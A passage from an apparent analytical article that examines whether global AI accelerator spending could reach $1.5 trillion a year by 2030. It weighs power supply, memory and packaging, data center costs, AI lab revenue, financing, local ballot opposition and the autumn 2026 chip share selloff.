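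Forecasts of electricity supply are much lower than 79 or 90 gigawatts a year. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, cited a forecast that global data center load would rise from 68 gigawatts in 2024 to 174 gigawatts in 2030, according to 董's *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*. That is about 18 gigawatts a year, less than Bernstein's estimate of what the world already ships. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* quotes a Bloomberg estimate that data centers' share of US electricity will rise from 5.9% in 2026 to about 12% in 2030. The United States uses just over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase equals about 30 gigawatts of continuous load. Bernstein expects US builders to add 44 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026 and 2027 alone.

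Either the electricity forecasts are too low or many chips will sit idle until power is available. Bernstein says shipments exceed new US capacity because chips are installed some time after they ship and because construction is shifting to other countries. OpenAI, for example, is working with the data center company Firmus on capacity in Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia.

Some new accelerators can use existing power supply, because owners can replace old chips at existing sites. If accelerators last five years, retiring those shipped in 2025 would free as much as 27 gigawatts in 2030. Buyers would still need at least 52 gigawatts of new supply that year, almost three times the yearly increase in Liu's forecast.

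A late grid connection is more likely to postpone spending than to cancel it. Phillips Robins et al. estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or just over 5% of its value. Developers therefore have reason to pay for faster power, but most projects would survive the loss. However, a purchase that slips from 2030 to 2031 would not count toward a forecast for 2030.

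### Memory and packaging

At Bernstein's prices, a Rubin GPU with its memory costs about $65,000, so $1.5 trillion would buy about 23 million of them. In August Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would install 2 million more GPUs over about two years. The world would have to buy more than eleven times that many in a single year.

Each GPU also needs advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its HBM. Packaging plants would have to handle almost eight times as many GPUs in 2030 as the 3 million Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The number of chips would be lower if they were more expensive, or higher if cheap custom chips made up a larger share.

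HBM makes up about 15% of the accelerator cost in a Vera Rubin rack and 27% in a Helios rack. At those shares, $1.5 trillion of accelerators would include $225 billion to $410 billion of HBM. Memory makers would have to sell two to four times the $100 billion that Micron, in 2024, expected the HBM market to exceed by 2030.

Part of the increase could come from higher prices. In June, Bernstein estimated that HBM4, the memory used in Vera Rubin, cost $16.60 per gigabyte and expected the price to reach about $53 in 2027. By October, Bernstein had cut its price assumption to $30.60. A rise from $16.60 to $53 would add about 18% to the cost of the accelerators in a rack, and so to the market AMD measures, without adding any computing power.

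Shortages can raise spending in this way even while they limit the number of chips. Nvidia said in August that its customers' plans would double its revenue in the next fiscal year, but that it had only enough supply for growth of about 70%, since raised to 75%. It also announced price increases, though it expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to 72–73% because memory costs were rising faster than its prices. AMD's server CPUs are a rough guide to the split between volume and price, as AMD's Hu said at a conference in June that about two-thirds of the growth in the company's CPU sales came from selling more units.

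High prices also encourage suppliers to build factories. Hu had never seen memory costs rise so much, but she expected new capacity and more efficient use of memory to solve the problem in the longer term. If that happens before 2030, accelerators will become cheaper and buyers will have to purchase more of them for annual spending to reach $1.5 trillion.

Nvidia has contracted for much of its near-term supply. At the margin it expects, its $390 billion of commitments to suppliers would support roughly $1.4 trillion of sales, about two years' worth at the level it forecasts for fiscal 2028. Kress said in November that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). But she had said in August that the largest parts fall in the first three years, so the agreements offer less support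 for the 2030 figure.

### The revenue needed to pay for it

Accelerators make up 42% of the cost of a Vera Rubin data center in Bernstein's model. At that share, $1.5 trillion of accelerators in 2030 would mean about $3.6 trillion of spending on data centers. At Helios's 31% share, the total would be $4.9 trillion. Liu cited $1.6 trillion for data center investment by 2030. He probably meant a yearly amount, because 106 gigawatts of new load would cost about $5 trillion at the $47 billion per gigawatt he gave. His $1.6 trillion is less than half of the data center spending that Su's forecast implies.

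Buyers' plans for the next year are compatible with Su's forecast. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to raise their capital expenditure from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Hyperscalers recently accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data center sales. If they pay for the same share of the $3.6 trillion, they would spend about $2 trillion on AI data centers in 2030, on top of their other capital expenditure. If accelerators stayed at about 24% of their capital expenditure, as in 2026, their total capital expenditure would have to reach $3.5 trillion. Their spending would have to grow by 15% a year after 2027 to reach $2 trillion and by 40% a year to reach $3.5 trillion.

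Data center owners must eventually recover this money from customers. On the middle path, with AMD's figure of $200 billion for 2025, buyers would spend about $4.3 trillion on accelerators from 2025 to 2030. If accelerators make up 42% of the cost of a data center, the data centers would cost $10.2 trillion in total. Bernstein spreads that cost evenly over six years, so depreciation would reach $1.7 trillion a year once all of them were running. Electricity would add about a fifth to that, for a total of $2 trillion a year before interest, staff, research or profit.

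The cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a 1-gigawatt data center with Blackwell servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, including a return on the capital. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A three-year life would raise the $2 trillion to about $3 trillion. Accounting rules don't settle which lifetime is right, and companies use different ones. Google depreciates its servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five.

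AI companies earn far less than this today. Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That revenue would have to grow 82% a year to reach $2 trillion in five years. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier, but that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue, about $50 billion, had barely changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

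The two labs do not have to earn the whole $2 trillion, because hyperscalers also use accelerators to improve search results and sell advertising, and other companies rent them for their own models. Still, $2 trillion is twenty times what the two labs, the best-known sellers of AI models, earn.

Rental prices are the best evidence that AI computing can pay for itself now. Huang has said that a gigawatt earns $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that this matches the price of deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more pay $10 billion to just under $20 billion a year, which is still more than Epoch AI's cost figure of $8.5 billion.

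The low price of long contracts suggests that many of the companies building data centers expect computing to become much cheaper before the contracts end, which casts some doubt on the forecast. Some of the discount is ordinary, since owners will accept less in return for guaranteed income, and some of the contracts may predate the current shortage. But an owner who expected rents to stay at $40 billion would be unlikely to settle for $10 billion.

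### Use against falling costs

Spending has to rise 4.4-fold from the middle estimate for 2026 to reach $1.5 trillion, even though each token will cost less to process. Nvidia advertises a 35-fold lower cost per token for Vera Rubin than for the previous generation. If the cost per token fell 35-fold between 2026 and 2030, and inference kept its share of spending, the number of tokens would have to grow about 150-fold.

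That is a huge increase, but AMD's slides showed 158-fold growth in two years. Growth will be harder to sustain from today's much higher level. Costs will also keep falling, since Nvidia plans another generation, Feynman, for 2028. If costs fell 35-fold again, the required increase would be more than 5,000-fold.

The advertised savings are probably too large to apply to all AI work. Bernstein's figures show that a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much arithmetic as a Blackwell rack and costs 1.8 times as much, so arithmetic per dollar only about doubles. At that rate, use would have to grow less than ninefold to meet the forecast. Actual savings should fall between the advertised level and the one Bernstein's figures imply, depending on how well the software uses the new hardware.

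Huang estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. He expected Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, to run between 400,000 and 4 million agents. He has a financial interest in this forecast, since Nvidia would profit if other companies did the same. But the mechanism is plausible, because agents can work around the clock and a company can add them much faster than it can hire people.

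Companies may still limit what they spend. In July a reporter asked Su why she expected such growth when businesses were already watching their token budgets. According to GamesBeat, she answered that customers would use AI more efficiently but also wanted to use it more as it became more useful. Her answer fits the past three years, but it would no longer hold if AI companies ran out of tasks worth more than their computing costs. Chip sales would not show this early because customers order so far ahead.

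### Contracts and borrowed money

The large contracts announced so far cover about 35 gigawatts. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia total 12 gigawatts, and AMD's agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cover up to 14. Nvidia is supporting nearly 2 gigawatts for another lab, and Amazon's 2 million GPUs would need roughly 6 to 8 gigawatts. The combined total is less than half of what buyers would have to install in 2030 alone, even though it is spread over several years and much of it is optional.

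Another reason for scepticism is that the same few labs appear in many of the contracts. Nvidia said in August that AI labs were growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles" could support. It had invested nearly $50 billion in them and arranged for six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from other investors. It expected the labs that rely on its financial support to contribute about a quarter of its business in the following year.

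Nvidia can afford much of this. It earned $65 billion in net income in the quarter to October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put its commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting supply contracts leaves about $150 billion for customers. Nvidia argues that its risk is limited because another customer could use the same chips if a lab failed to pay.

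That argument works if one lab fails in a growing market. If several labs failed because customers were not paying enough for AI, other buyers would probably want fewer chips too, and the chips' resale value would fall just when Nvidia and the lenders needed it.

Venture capital is another source of money that depends on confidence. According to Nvidia, investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and the companies spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing. That would be about $280 billion, though not all in one year. Cloud companies also have more than $2 trillion of signed but unfilled orders, which are stronger evidence because customers have committed to pay. But some of those customers are probably the labs, which need investors' money to pay for their orders.

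### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures restrict construction, and opponents elsewhere may copy them. Each lost site makes it harder to supply even the lower estimates of the power needed.

Developers can move to friendlier towns or other countries, as Bernstein thinks they are already doing. They can also put newer chips in existing buildings. Nvidia says the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease could go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. Local bans are therefore more likely to limit how many gigawatts are built than how much is spent, at least at first. If bans spread widely enough to slow the whole industry, higher spending per gigawatt could make up for only part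 of the lost spending.

### What investors concluded in the autumn

The PHLX index of chip company shares lost about a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Reuters attributed the sharp fall on 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Much the same objections apply to the $1.5 trillion forecast.

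However, investors could expect the accelerator market to keep growing and still pay less for chip companies if they thought competition or memory costs would reduce margins. Nvidia also announced Huang's resignation over personal conduct on 12 November, which gave investors a reason to sell unrelated to demand. Five days later, the company raised its growth outlook.

Nvidia knows more than investors do about orders for 2027, so its outlook is the better guide to that year. Neither knows what orders will be in 2030. Investors' reaction is harder to interpret because they were responding to many kinds of news at once, but they don't have Nvidia's incentive to promote chip sales.

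Past forecasts give the optimists some support, since buyers spent more than AMD's first three forecasts implied, assuming a constant growth rate. People who doubted the $500 billion figure also had reasons that seemed sensible at the time. But this forecast would require spending to rise by hundreds of billions of dollars each year, rather than the tens of billions the early forecasts required. Su told reporters in July that anyone predicting the size of a market is "probably not going to be right".

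The fall in share prices could also reduce spending directly. Labs and smaller cloud companies rely on investors and lenders to pay for chips before their customers pay them. If lower share prices make that money scarcer or more expensive, these companies will have to buy fewer accelerators, even if demand for AI keeps growing. Hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses could take over some of the orders, but they would then have to cover more of the $3.6 trillion themselves.
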